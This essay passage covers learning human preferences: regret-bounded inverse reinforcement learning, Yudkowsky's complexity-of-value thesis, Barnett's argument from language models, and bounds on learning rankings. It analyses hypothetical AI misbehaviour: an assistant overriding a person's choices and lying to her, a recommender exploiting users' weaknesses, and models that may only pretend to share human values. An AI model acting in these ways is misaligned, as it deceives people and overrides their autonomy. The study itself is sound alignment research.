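Some methods estimate each person's skill or level of random error together with the reward function. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that such methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even when it is a mistake. Their own method requires the observer to state only a maximum regret for each person, without modelling the errors, and keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits.

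Suppose Ana has a sister with identical tastes who eats fruit every evening. The observer assumes that over ten evenings Ana loses at most 4 and her sister at most 1. If their tastes changed with tiredness, the sister would lose 4, which exceeds her limit. If they always want fruit, Ana loses 4 and her sister loses nothing, so both are within their limits. Of the four reward functions considered earlier, only "fruit always" fits these limits.

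Adding people to the data never enlarges the set of surviving reward functions. Kim and colleagues proved that the set can shrink to the right one even if nobody in the data behaves almost optimally, as long as people's limits together rule out every seriously wrong reward function. They also proved that two standard methods can keep a fixed error in cases where their own method's error can be made as small as desired. Their method did better than the alternatives they tried in experiments with grid mazes and language model fine-tuning.

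However, the conclusion depends mostly on the limits on regret. If the observer had assumed that Ana loses at most 1 and her sister at most 4, they would have concluded from the same desserts that the sisters' tastes change with tiredness. A limit on someone's regret is a normative assumption, because it is a claim about how far their behaviour falls short of what they want. If the limit is too strict, it can exclude the truth. Assigning equal rewards to everything satisfies any set of limits, so the observer also needs a rule to exclude that possibility.

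### Is rough rationality good enough?

An engineer might reply that this matters little, because treating people as roughly rational already works. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16–24%.

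Paul Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) makes the best-known opposing argument. Christiano calls the problem "easy" because he allows the observer unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in any situation. Even then, to do better than the person, an assistant must separate their wants from their mistakes, so any error in its model of their mistakes becomes an error in what it tries to achieve.

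The success with routes does little to answer Christiano. Drivers get plenty of practice on familiar roads and soon learn when they have chosen badly, so their systematic errors are probably small. A poor suggestion delays them by a few minutes, and they can ignore it. Rough rationality is a reasonable assumption there, but a poor one for an assistant meant to help Ana with her willpower, because it would lead the assistant to serve her cake.

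### Knowing someone's weaknesses

A system that learns how people go wrong can also use that knowledge against them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos for a user each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video relate to what the user enjoys, and another five, such as cliffhangers, relate to the user's weaknesses. The chance that the user finishes a video is

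exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²),

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The user benefits only from a small Δ_R, and watching a poorly matched video is worse than doing something else.

A recommender that knew everything about the user got about 77% of its videos watched to the end, but left the user worse off, with an average reward of −2.4. One that always chose the video the user would most enjoy got only 46% watched to the end, but gave the user a reward of about +3. A recommender that started out knowing only the user's preferences did the least harm at first, but did more harm as it learned the user's weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that a system should learn people's values directly, rather than learning their biases first and then inferring their values from their behaviour.

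The harm in this simulation comes from the recommender's goal, since the system that chose what users would most enjoy also had information about their preferences but benefited them. But engineers are likely to develop a system's goal by trial and error, and until they finish, the system may have information about people's weaknesses without having the right goal. Listing biases and calibrating on known tasks both give a system that kind of information.

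Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even with the right reward function, a system that maximises a person's reward gains by overriding their choices if the person is not fully rational. If Ana is weak-willed, an assistant could raise her total reward over ten evenings from 6 to 10 by locking the cake away. It would do so whether or not she agreed, because a reward function that covers only desserts assigns no value to her choosing for herself.

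## How long is the shortest description of human values?

If the assistant's reward function included Ana's wish to choose for herself, the assistant would have a reason not to lock the cake away. But it might falsely tell her that the shop had run out of cake, so someone would have to add honesty too. Nobody knows how long the list of values would have to be before a capable system could safely act on it.

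Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued since 2007 that even the shortest description of human values would be very long. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines an AI that must be finished before it starts running and that learns nothing more from people afterwards. According to the *complexity-of-value thesis*, such an AI would act acceptably only if its preferences contained a large amount of information, and no short program written without looking at people would specify what they want.

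### Length and identifiability

This claim is separate from the theorem that every reward function fits a person's behaviour under some planner. The theorem applies even to Ana's desserts, where the reward function takes only four bits to write down.

Preferences with a long description can still be easy to learn. Suppose a stamp collector likes or dislikes each of a million stamps, with no pattern, and ticks the ones she likes on an order form. Her preferences take about a million bits to describe, but an observer who knows that she fills in forms truthfully can learn them all by reading the form.

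So proving that human values are simple, or that they are complex, would not help Ana's observer. An observer convinced that human values are complex might reject every short reward function, including zero reward. But the greedy pair would remain, because its reward function contains the person's whole policy and is therefore long enough to pass.

### Why expect a long description?

The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Yudkowsky argues that these do not reduce to one another, and that people do not, for example, want freedom only because it makes them happy. A system whose only goal was happiness might give people slightly more freedom if it could change little, but a very powerful one would produce more happiness by keeping a huge number of brains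 in constant bliss. Anyone who dislikes that outcome wants something besides happiness.

Evolution offers one explanation for the variety of human values. Our ancestors could not calculate how a meal or a friendship would affect their number of grandchildren, so natural selection gave them separate drives for food, sex, company, status and much else. These drives now operate even when they don't lead to reproduction, as when people have sex using contraception. If the drives arose separately, there is little reason to expect one short rule to generate them all.

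Yudkowsky contrasts learning values with learning facts, which does seem to have a simple core. A learner can prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence, and this same method let people whose ancestors evolved to find fruit trees work out how the planets move. Without a similar core for values, a system that handles three kinds of moral problem well may fail on a fourth.

He also argues that, since almost no long strings can be compressed much, we should expect failure from attempts to compress human values into a single principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's reduction of them to pleasure. This is less convincing, because it applies to strings chosen at random, and evolution did not produce our values that way.

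#### Leaving something out

The thesis matters more if a description of human values that leaves out a little can be much worse than a complete one. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The user asked only for distance, but also cares about her life, health, state of mind and perhaps the family dog.

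If an exact specification of human values takes 1,000 bytes, a system with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, a problem Yudkowsky calls the *fragility of value*. For example, the missing bytes might contain the requirement that a good life be lived by someone conscious. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a related view, that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value of the best ones. A future counts as less than half as good as the best if getting it for certain would be worse than a 50:50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction.

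The fragility claim seems true of only some components of human values. If Ana's assistant doesn't know that she likes blue plates, she loses very little, but if it doesn't know about her nut allergy, it could kill her. The danger also depends on the range of options. An assistant choosing from ten nut-free desserts doesn't need to know about the allergy. The device in Yudkowsky's story is dangerous because it searches every physically possible way to move someone.

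A safe system might also need much less than a full description. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that a motivation to reject rogue actions matters most, and that it need not use human concepts or aim at the same long-term outcomes as people. This is compatible with the complexity of value, because a rule against locking Ana's cupboards is much shorter than an account of what makes her life go well. The rule still has to work in every dangerous situation the system meets.

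### What the genome can hold

The innate part of what humans want has to fit in the genome, which has about 3 billion bases. Each base is one of four chemical letters, so it carries two bits. The innate part can therefore take up at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, tried to lower the cap to 25 megabytes, or 200 million bits, by estimating how much information selection can maintain against mutation. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote Yudkowsky's simulation and got results suggesting that selection could maintain far more. Yudkowsky added a correction acknowledging that the whole genome could be meaningful if this result holds generally.

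Even the lower cap would not refute the thesis. A page of Python with 3,000 characters takes 3 kilobytes, so 25 megabytes would fill more than 8,000 pages and the full genome would fill 250,000. If only a thousandth of the genome shaped what people want, that would still be 250 pages. The cap does rule out the idea that innate values are too complex for any computer to store.

It also leaves out everything people learn. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that the genome contains none of the information an organism picks up during its life. They give the example of someone who grows up where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest, and who predictably comes to agree. No gene mentions interest. An upper limit for an adult needs more terms:

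K(values) ≤ K(genome) + K(surroundings) + K(extraction rule) + a constant.

The surroundings include the womb, the person's upbringing and the chemistry that turns DNA into a body. The extraction rule separates what the person wants from everything else about them, given their fully developed brain. Nobody has such a rule, and writing one would mean solving the problem that Ana's observer cannot solve.

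### Do people want only what they can understand?

A different argument for a short description is that people can want only what they can think about, and they can think about only fairly simple things. For example, nobody in the Stone Age wanted low inflation, because nobody had the concept of inflation.

People often judge things in ways they can't explain. Ana can tell at once whether a song moves her, but she couldn't write down the rule, and a program that always agreed with her might need a detailed model of her hearing and memory. Her brain limits how complex her tastes can be, but it contains far more than she can put into words. Her opinions of the songs she has heard may also be a poor guide to what she would think of very different music.

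The argument works better for a system that only has to avoid damaging what people value. An assistant can avoid deleting Ana's music without knowing why she likes it. It needs to know what she cares about, which she can probably tell it, and what would count as damage.

### Writing values down and pointing at them

The phrase "what this person would endorse on reflection" has 44 characters, or 352 bits, and seems to cover everything a person wants. It refers to the person's values without listing any of them, much as "the number in Ana's phone under Mum" refers to a number without giving its digits.

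Yudkowsky's thesis allows for this, since it covers only "non-meta" solutions. In the discussion under the original Arbital copy of *Complexity of value*, he explains that a meta solution adds a level of indirection. For instance, a system might learn values from labelled examples and ask about ambiguous cases. One commenter argues that people would want some indirection even if their values were simple. Even if everyone were certain that they wanted only as much diamond as possible, it would be unwise to commit permanently to a specification of that goal.

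The 352 bits are enough only for a reader who already knows what the words mean. A program needs definitions of "person", "endorse" and "reflection". Ana might reach different conclusions depending on whether she reflects for an hour or for ten years, and whether she does so alone or with someone persuasive. Choosing among these versions requires normative assumptions. In the list of subtopics in *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky describes the rules for deriving true values from observations of people as still unsolved.

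#### The cost of following a pointer

Evaluating a pointer can also take a very long time. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* (2026) argues that human values may have a low Kolmogorov complexity but an enormous Kt, Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The paper's reason is that judging a single action by those values means simulating a person's full deliberation.

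Some invented numbers show how the two measures compare. Here Kt uses the time for a single judgement.

| Description | Length in bits | Steps per judgement | Kt in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate Ana's reflection | 10,000 | 10^30 | 10,100 |
| List her values in full | 100,000,000 | 10^9 | 100,000,030 |
| "Whatever makes her smile" | 5,000 | 10^9 | 5,030 |

A computer carrying out 10^18 steps a second would need about 32,000 years to decide on one dessert by simulating Ana's reflection. This running time adds only 100 bits to the pointer's Kt, which is still far lower than that of the full list. Kt correctly treats the difference between writing preferences down and pointing to them as a trade-off between length and time, but it gives time too little weight to make the pointer's Kt enormous.

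A fixed time limit captures the practical difficulty better. If the assistant has one second, it cannot use the simulation. The shortest description left is the one about smiling, which may fit most of the examples the assistant has seen. *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI* correctly warns that a learner with limited computing power may settle for a convenient substitute.

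Yudkowsky considers a much more extreme pointer, a Turing machine (a very simple kind of computer) with only 100 states that might pick out human values by running evolution repeatedly until it produced a species like us. A machine of that size with two tape symbols takes only about 1,700 bits to describe. Yudkowsky excludes it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing power and would create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. The thesis is therefore about descriptions that people could acceptably use, and it could be true even if the Kolmogorov complexity of human values is tiny.

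### What do language models show?

By 2023, anyone could ask a language model whether blowing up a building is a good way to rescue someone. Barnett (2023) argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should have changed some minds at MIRI.

Matthew Barnett separates the task of specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person from the task of making an AI pursue what that function rates highly. He argues that MIRI's researchers had expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was well on the way to completing the first. It gave sensible answers to moral questions in a form that people could read and a program could use. Barnett stresses that he is not claiming that MIRI predicted AI would fail to understand human values.

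A commenter summarized Barnett's argument as follows: a very short message now points to roughly human values, namely to call GPT and ask it what is good. Barnett agreed that this was reasonably accurate. Another commenter objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short and solves nothing. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision.

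Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent system to have trouble predicting what people approve of. In his view, the complexity of value matters because engineers have to give the system complex preferences, and they have no reliable way to give it even simple ones. In 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that the essay is about what an AI would need to want, not what it could predict.

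Barnett seems to be right that if a short pointer to a good enough function exists, the function's length is no longer an obstacle to specifying the goal. The remaining difficulty is making a system pursue whatever its designers point at, which would arise even if they wanted only diamonds. But "good enough" is a demanding condition. GPT-4 judged ordinary cases well, whereas a powerful system searching for highly rated outcomes would look for the strange cases where the ratings are wrong, as the device did with the burning building.

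#### Knowing and caring

The debate then turned to whether friendly behaviour is evidence of friendly goals. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because companies train them to sound friendly and many different goals could produce that behaviour. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu answer that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to work might also be plotting to poison everyone, but that this is implausible without specific evidence. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett likewise accepts that GPT-4 might only be pretending to care about morality, but finds it more plausible that its training generalised well.

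Observing an AI raises the same problem as Ana's desserts. Everything a model has done can fit both wanting to help and wanting something else but helping for now because that serves its goal. Barnett prefers the simpler explanation, but simplicity alone cannot identify what an agent wants. We trust the colleague because we know a great deal about how people work, and it is debatable how much of that knowledge applies to a language model. But Barnett and colleagues make a fair criticism of the book, that a theory compatible with any behaviour gains no support from bad behaviour either. Lawfare's review of the book lists the difficulty of alignment among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

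### Length given what a learner already knows

Barnett's short message is short only because the language model already exists. The *conditional complexity* K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when it has x as an input. For a model and a person's values,

K(model, values) ≈ K(model) + K(values | model),

up to a small logarithmic term. Nearly all of the length can be in the model, while the values add very little.

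In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) estimated a quantity of this kind, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to a model's weights. Their programs contained prompts, compressed training examples or small sets of extra weights. One program of 4,358 bits raised the score of a model with 32 billion weights to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. None of the models they tested had scored above 30% on these problems unaided.

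Their results for following instructions are more relevant to the dispute. With random weights, the model Olmo3-7B scored at most 26.6%, whatever program they added. After its initial training on text, it could reach 68.5%, but only with a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. After its developers trained it further to be useful, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference. The further training had apparently put most of the missing information into the weights.

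These figures support Barnett's claim that a short message can elicit a lot from a trained model. They are only upper limits, since shorter programs may exist, and the count leaves out standard Python libraries. The developers' further training included training data for this test. More importantly, the test checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. Obeying such instructions is far easier to define than what someone would endorse on reflection.

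A better model also shortens the descriptions of the wrong goals. Once the model contains a lot of information about people, "what people would approve of if they saw it" takes about as few bits to specify as "what is good for people". One commenter on Barnett's essay therefore argues that the important question is which goal, among those that do well in training, is simplest to describe given the model. If the right goal takes 2,000 bits and a rival takes 1,950, a simplicity prior makes the rival about 10^15 times as probable. Only evidence that distinguishes the two goals could outweigh that difference.

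For a learner, then, the relevant length is K(values | data), where the data include all the information it already has. This length has to be compared with the same quantity for rival goals. In Ana's case, if the learner has learned her policy and narrowed the explanations to changing taste and weak will, one more bit is enough to identify the right one, but observing more of her dessert choices will not provide it. A learner trained on what people write about cravings may not need that bit if it assumes Ana means it when she calls the cake a mistake.

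## How fast does the number of possible preferences grow?

Ana's desserts came in only two kinds, so her observer could list every candidate reward function on one sheet of paper. Real desserts differ in more ways, and each extra feature multiplies the number of preferences she might have.

If desserts differ in three yes-or-no features (cake or fruit, warm or cold, with or without cream), there are 2^3 = 8 possible desserts. If Ana is never indifferent between two desserts, her preferences rank all eight from best to worst. Any of the eight could come first, any of the other seven second, and so on, so there are 8! = 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 40,320 possible rankings. A fourth feature doubles the number of desserts to 16 but raises the number of rankings to 16!, or about 21 trillion. In general, n yes-or-no features make N = 2^n outcomes and N! rankings. Such growth, exponential or faster in the number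 of features, is called a *combinatorial explosion*.

### How many questions would it take?

Suppose Ana will truthfully answer any question of the form "would you rather have this dessert or that one?" Each answer divides the rankings that are still possible into two groups and rules one of them out. If the observer is unlucky, the larger group survives, so no question is certain to eliminate more than half. After m answers, N!/2^m or more rankings may remain. To be sure of reaching a single ranking, the observer therefore needs

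m ≥ log₂(N!).

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, note that a ranking of N items takes log₂(N!) bits to specify and that each comparison supplies at most one bit. Ordinary sorting methods come close to the minimum number of comparisons this implies.

| Features | Outcomes | Possible rankings | Minimum comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | about 2.6 × 10^35 | 118 |
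| 10 | 1,024 | a number with 2,640 digits | about 8,770 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | a number with about 5.9 million digits | about 19.5 million |

At five seconds a question, Ana would need 12 hours to reveal her ranking of desserts with 10 features, and three years of answering nonstop if they had 20.

An assistant that only has to serve Ana's favourite dessert needs only N − 1 comparisons, because every other dessert must lose at least one comparison before the assistant can rule it out, and each comparison has one loser. For 20 features, that is still more than a million comparisons. Ana could name her favourite in 20 words, one for each feature, but that wouldn't help the assistant when the shop has run out of it.

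### Planners multiply faster

A ranking describes Ana's choices only if she always takes what she prefers. Without that assumption, the observer must also infer her planner, and there are far more possible planners than rankings of a few desserts.

If Ana faces s situations and chooses between two desserts in each, her policy takes s bits to write down, one for each situation. If every reward is either 0 or 1, a reward function takes 2s bits, one for each dessert in each situation, so there are 4^s reward functions. A full description of a planner lists a policy for each reward function, which takes s × 4^s bits.

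| Situations | Bits for a policy | Bits for a reward function | Bits for an arbitrary planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5,120 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10,485,760 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | about 2.2 × 10^13 |

With two situations, tired and rested, 32 bits are enough to specify any of the 4.3 billion possible planners. With ten situations, specifying an arbitrary planner takes 10,485,760 bits, or about 1.3 megabytes. An observer who watches Ana in all ten learns only 10 of those bits, and doesn't know which of the 1,048,576 possible reward functions they correspond to.

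### Most rankings have no short description

People don't reason or choose by consulting a random table, so favouring short descriptions might reduce these numbers to a manageable size. A counting argument shows how many possibilities this would have to exclude.

As with Ana's coin-toss tables, there are too few short programs to describe most rankings. The weights in the simplicity prior add up to at most 1, so at most 2^L programs have L bits or fewer. If L = log₂(N!) − c, that is at most N!/2^c programs, and some of them print things other than rankings. So fewer than one ranking in 2^c has a description at least c bits shorter than log₂(N!).

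For c = 20, that is fewer than one in a million. A page of Python holds about 24,000 bits, while an arbitrary ranking of desserts with 20 features takes 19.5 million. The fraction of these rankings that fit on a page is therefore about 2^−19,400,000.

Almost all possible preferences are therefore incompressible. Someone with a typical ranking might like cream on warm cake from a blue plate but hate it on warm cake from a white one, with no pattern in her preferences that would let an observer skip much of the list. A learner can succeed only if human preferences are more regular than a typical ranking.

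Human preferences are almost certainly not arbitrary rankings. With 60 yes-or-no features, storing an arbitrary ranking would take about 8 billion gigabytes, which no brain could hold. Anyone who can consistently compare any two such outcomes must be using a far shorter description. That description could still be very long. The human genome's 750 megabytes would be enormous for a list of values, yet tiny compared with the full ranking. So Yudkowsky can be right that human values have no short description, even though they are far simpler than most of the alternatives.

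A short description doesn't guarantee quick learning, though. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) describes an example from the computer scientist Dana Angluin. A shop sells 20 pairs of shoes, and a buyer will pay $1 for any bundle that contains a complete pair, or for one secret set of 20 shoes, one from each pair. The secret set takes only 20 bits to write down, a left or right for each pair. But asking about a bundle with a complete pair reveals nothing new, and asking about any other bundle can only confirm or rule out one possible set. The shop would need about 524,000 questions on average to find the secret set.

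The shop can predict nearly all of her purchases without finding the exception. That is good enough if the exception is a set of odd shoes, but not if it is a combination of foods that would make her seriously ill.

### Predicting instead of identifying

In most learning theory, a learner only has to predict well. *Sample complexity* is the number of observations it needs to reach a stated accuracy. In the standard version, the learner sees choices drawn at random and then has to predict new ones drawn in the same way. With probability at least 1 − δ, it should be wrong about at most a fraction ε of them.

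The number of observations depends on how flexible the class of candidate preferences is. A class *shatters* a set of questions if every possible pattern of answers fits some preference in the class. Its *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of questions it shatters. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, explain that the sample complexity grows in proportion to

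(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Suppose Ana chooses between cake and fruit, between tea and coffee, and between jazz and silence. All eight patterns of answers fit some ranking, so rankings shatter these three questions. They can't shatter the questions of cake or fruit, fruit or cheese, and cheese or cake, because no ranking fits someone who picks cake over fruit, fruit over cheese, and cheese over cake. Any N different pairs taken from N outcomes include a loop like this one, but N − 1 pairs can avoid it. The VC dimension of rankings, which is the largest number of questions they can shatter, is therefore N − 1. Twenty yes-or-no features give 2^20 outcomes and a dimension of 1,048,575. The growth is exponential in the number of features, and accepting some wrong predictions does not change that. If there is no limit on the number of outcomes, the dimension is infinite.

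#### Learning from shopping

Economists usually observe purchases, not answers to questions. In *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012) study a shopper who faces new prices and a new budget every day, drawn from an unknown distribution, and buys the best bundle she can afford. They distinguish fitting her past purchases from predicting her future ones. It is fairly easy to find a utility function (a function that gives each bundle a number for how much she wants it) that fits everything she has bought. Sydney Afriat proved that if any increasing utility function fits a finite list of purchases, so does one with a convenient shape made of flat pieces. But a function built this way tends to have a description about as long as the list itself, so it doesn't compress the data, and there is little reason to trust its predictions.

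Zadimoghaddam and Roth cite a 2006 proof by Beigman and Vohra that the class of all increasing, concave utility functions is too flexible to learn by any method. (*Concave* means, roughly, that mixtures are at least as good as extremes.) No finite number of purchases guarantees useful predictions for every distribution of prices and budgets. The proof shows that a variant of the VC dimension, used when predictions are quantities, is infinite for this class.

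The situation is very different if the shopper's utility is *linear*, meaning that each good has a fixed value per unit and the values add up. She then buys the good that gives the most value for money until it runs out, and moves on to the next best. If she buys all the cherries at 3 a bowl before any plums at 2 a bowl, a bowl of cherries must be worth at least 1.5 times as much to her as a bowl of plums. If she starts with the plums when cherries cost 5 and plums still cost 2, the ratio is at most 2.5. Zadimoghaddam and Roth narrow down the ratio for every pair of goods in this way. For d goods, they need about d² ln(d²/δ)/δ purchases, where δ is both the allowed error and the allowed chance of failure.

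Balcan, Daniely and colleagues reduced this to roughly d/ε in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (2014), and proved that no method can do substantially better. For 20 goods and an error of 1%, the older formula gives about 424,000 purchases and the newer one 2,000, ignoring constant factors. Some other forms of utility are even easier to learn. Someone who only wants goods in fixed proportions, such as one part gin to three parts tonic, reveals those proportions in a single purchase, however many goods there are.

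So the same shopping record can be far too little, barely enough or far more than enough to infer the shopper's preferences, depending on what the observer assumed beforehand. All of these results also depend on the assumption that the shopper buys what she wants most.

#### More realistic theories need more data

Basu and Echenique show that a more realistic theory of choice can make preferences harder to learn. They look at choices with uncertain results, such as whether to plan a picnic or a trip to the cinema before knowing the weather. The possible kinds of weather are the *states of the world*, and each plan yields a particular amount in each state. They compare three theories, assuming in each case that the person cares only about the amounts and neither likes nor dislikes risk.

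- In *expected utility*, the person gives each state a probability and picks the plan with the highest average payoff.
- In *Choquet expected utility*, the person gives a weight to every set of states, and the weight of "rain or snow" need not be the sum of the weights of "rain" and "snow".
- In *max-min expected utility*, the person has a whole collection of probability estimates in mind and judges each plan by whichever estimate makes it look worst.

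| Theory | VC dimension, 10 states | VC dimension, 20 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 10 | 20 |
| Choquet expected utility | at least 252 | at least 184,756 |
| Max-min expected utility | infinite | infinite |

The two more flexible theories can explain choices that no single set of probabilities can. For example, many people would rather bet on a drum with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. This pattern is known as the Ellsberg paradox. However, an observer needs exponentially more choices to learn a person's Choquet weights, and no number of choices is enough for the max-min theory once there are three or more states. With two states, the max-min theory has dimension 2.

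Basu and Echenique also use the VC dimension to measure how easily evidence could refute a theory. With ten states, an economist could write a questionnaire of 252 questions for which any combination of answers fits Choquet expected utility, so the answers could not test the theory. The planners that can turn any reward function into Ana's policy have this defect in an extreme form, because no behaviour could refute them.

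The VC dimension of the max-min theory becomes finite under the modest restriction that its collection of probability estimates is a shape with a limited number of corners. However, counting a model's adjustable numbers isn't a reliable way to judge its flexibility, because some models with only one such number have an infinite VC dimension.

### Dividing things between two people

A learner can sometimes avoid this problem by asking directly about the decision it has to make instead of learning all the preferences. Blum and colleagues give the example of a collector who will pay $100 for a complete set but at most $50 if anything is missing, bidding against someone who would pay at most $50 for the whole set. The auctioneer can give everything to the collector without knowing what either of them would pay for the thousands of smaller bundles.

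In the worst case, no such shortcut exists. Suppose Ana and her sister inherit 30 objects and want the division with the highest total value to the two of them. A lamp may be worth more together with its matching table, so each sister may need to value every set of objects separately. There are 2^30 − 1 non-empty sets, more than a billion. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any method guaranteed to find the best division of L objects may require communicating at least 2^L − 1 numbers, as many as it takes to describe one person's values in full. This applies to any system of questions, bids or bargaining, even if both people are honest and know exactly what they want.

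The proof is short and rather elegant. Given Ana's values v, choose values for her sister that make every division equally good:

w(S) = v(everything) − v(everything except S).

For example, suppose Ana values the lamp at 3, the table at 4 and both together at 10. Her sister then values the lamp at 10 − 4 = 6, the table at 10 − 3 = 7 and both together at 10. If Ana takes the lamp and her sister takes the table, the total value is 3 + 7 = 10. If they swap, it is 4 + 6 = 10, and if either of them takes both, it is also 10.

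Now suppose two different cases lead to exactly the same conversation. In one, Ana has values v and her sister has the matching values w. In the other, Ana has v′ and her sister has w′. Each sister responds only to her own values and to what she has heard, so the same conversation would also happen if Ana had v and her sister had w′, or if Ana had v′ and her sister had w. In all four cases, Ana gets the same set of objects, S.

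If Ana has v and her sister has w′, the total value is v(S) − v′(S) plus a constant, so S must maximise v − v′. If Ana has v′ and her sister has w, S must maximise v′ − v, and so minimise v − v′. Since the same S does both, v − v′ must be the same for every set. It is zero for the empty set, which v and v′ both value at zero, so v and v′ are identical. Different values therefore need different conversations, so there must be at least as many conversations as ways for Ana to value the objects.

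The sisters can always get at least half of the best possible total by giving everything to whichever of them values the whole lot more. To guarantee more than half, they may still need to exchange at least 155 million bits, one for each way to choose 15 objects out of 30. Nisan and Segal derive this bound using people who value any set of more than 15 objects at 1, any set of fewer than 15 at 0, and each set of exactly 15 at either 0 or 1.

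These are worst cases, and few families have values like that. Nisan and Segal also found probability distributions for which the average amount of communication is exponential, but they don't claim that these are realistic. If each object has a fixed value regardless of the others, 30 prices are enough. But if the only change is that objects become less valuable the more someone already has, finding the best division is again exponentially hard in the worst case.

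### How structure cuts the numbers down

An optician can find a good prescription among millions by asking "better or worse?" a handful of times. Jamieson and Nowak suggest that this works because the optician understands how the prescriptions are related, and they prove a theorem about similar cases. The theorem assumes that every outcome is a known point in d-dimensional space, and that the person has an ideal point in that space and always prefers whichever outcome is closer to it.

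Suppose 1,024 desserts differ only in sweetness and richness, so the number of attributes, d, is 2. The number of possible rankings then falls from a number with 2,640 digits to about 137 billion, and the minimum number of comparisons falls from about 8,770 to 37. In general, the number of rankings of N items grows roughly as N^(2d) instead of N!. Jamieson and Nowak's method uses earlier answers to choose each question, skips any question whose answer already follows from them, and on average needs only a small multiple of d log N comparisons.

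The method depends on being able to choose the questions. If someone picks them at random, finding the exact ranking takes nearly all of the 523,776 possible pairs, and half of them give only about a one in four chance of success. This is a problem for an observer who can only watch, because Ana rarely has to choose between the one pair of desserts that would settle her ranking. A rough estimate of her ideal point would take far fewer observations.

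#### Smoothness

A weaker assumption is that people don't change their behaviour abruptly. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) assumes that a small change in prices or income changes a shopper's purchases by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Then any similarly smooth model that fits enough randomly sampled purchases must be close to the shopper's real choices. This lets an economist work out how many purchases it takes to detect a given departure from rationality. Without such a calculation, ten consistent purchases prove little, because a shopper who chose at random could also make them.

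Assuming smoothness makes an infinite problem finite, but the problem can still be very large. Observing a shopper at every combination of ten prices for each of two goods takes 100 shopping trips. For 20 goods, it takes 10^20. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on how fast purchases change may be hard to determine in practice. The smoothness assumption is also not always compatible with the others. A shopper with linear utility violates it, because she can switch entirely from plums to cherries when the price of cherries drops by a penny.

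#### Counting what there is to learn

An assistant that books holidays might describe each one by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a sea view, breakfast or a direct flight. The simplest preference model is *additive utility*, which uses 20 numbers, one for the value of each feature, and adds up the values of the features a holiday has. A richer model adds a correction for each of the 190 pairs of features, so it needs 210 numbers.

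A *conditional preference network* instead records statements such as "with fish, white wine rather than red, other things being equal". Each feature has a short list of other features, its *parents*, that affect which value the person prefers. Take a dinner with a main course, a wine and a dessert. If the preferred main course depends on nothing, the wine on the main course, and the dessert on both, the network has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 statements. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, show that if there are n yes-or-no features with at most k parents each, and no circular dependence, the largest network has

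(n − k)2^k + 2^k − 1

statements. Its growth is exponential in the number of parents, but only linear in the number of features.

| Model | 3 features | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive utility | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Additive utility with pairs | 6 | 55 | 210 |
| Conditional preference network, at most 2 parents | 7 | 35 | 75 |
| Arbitrary utility | 7 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

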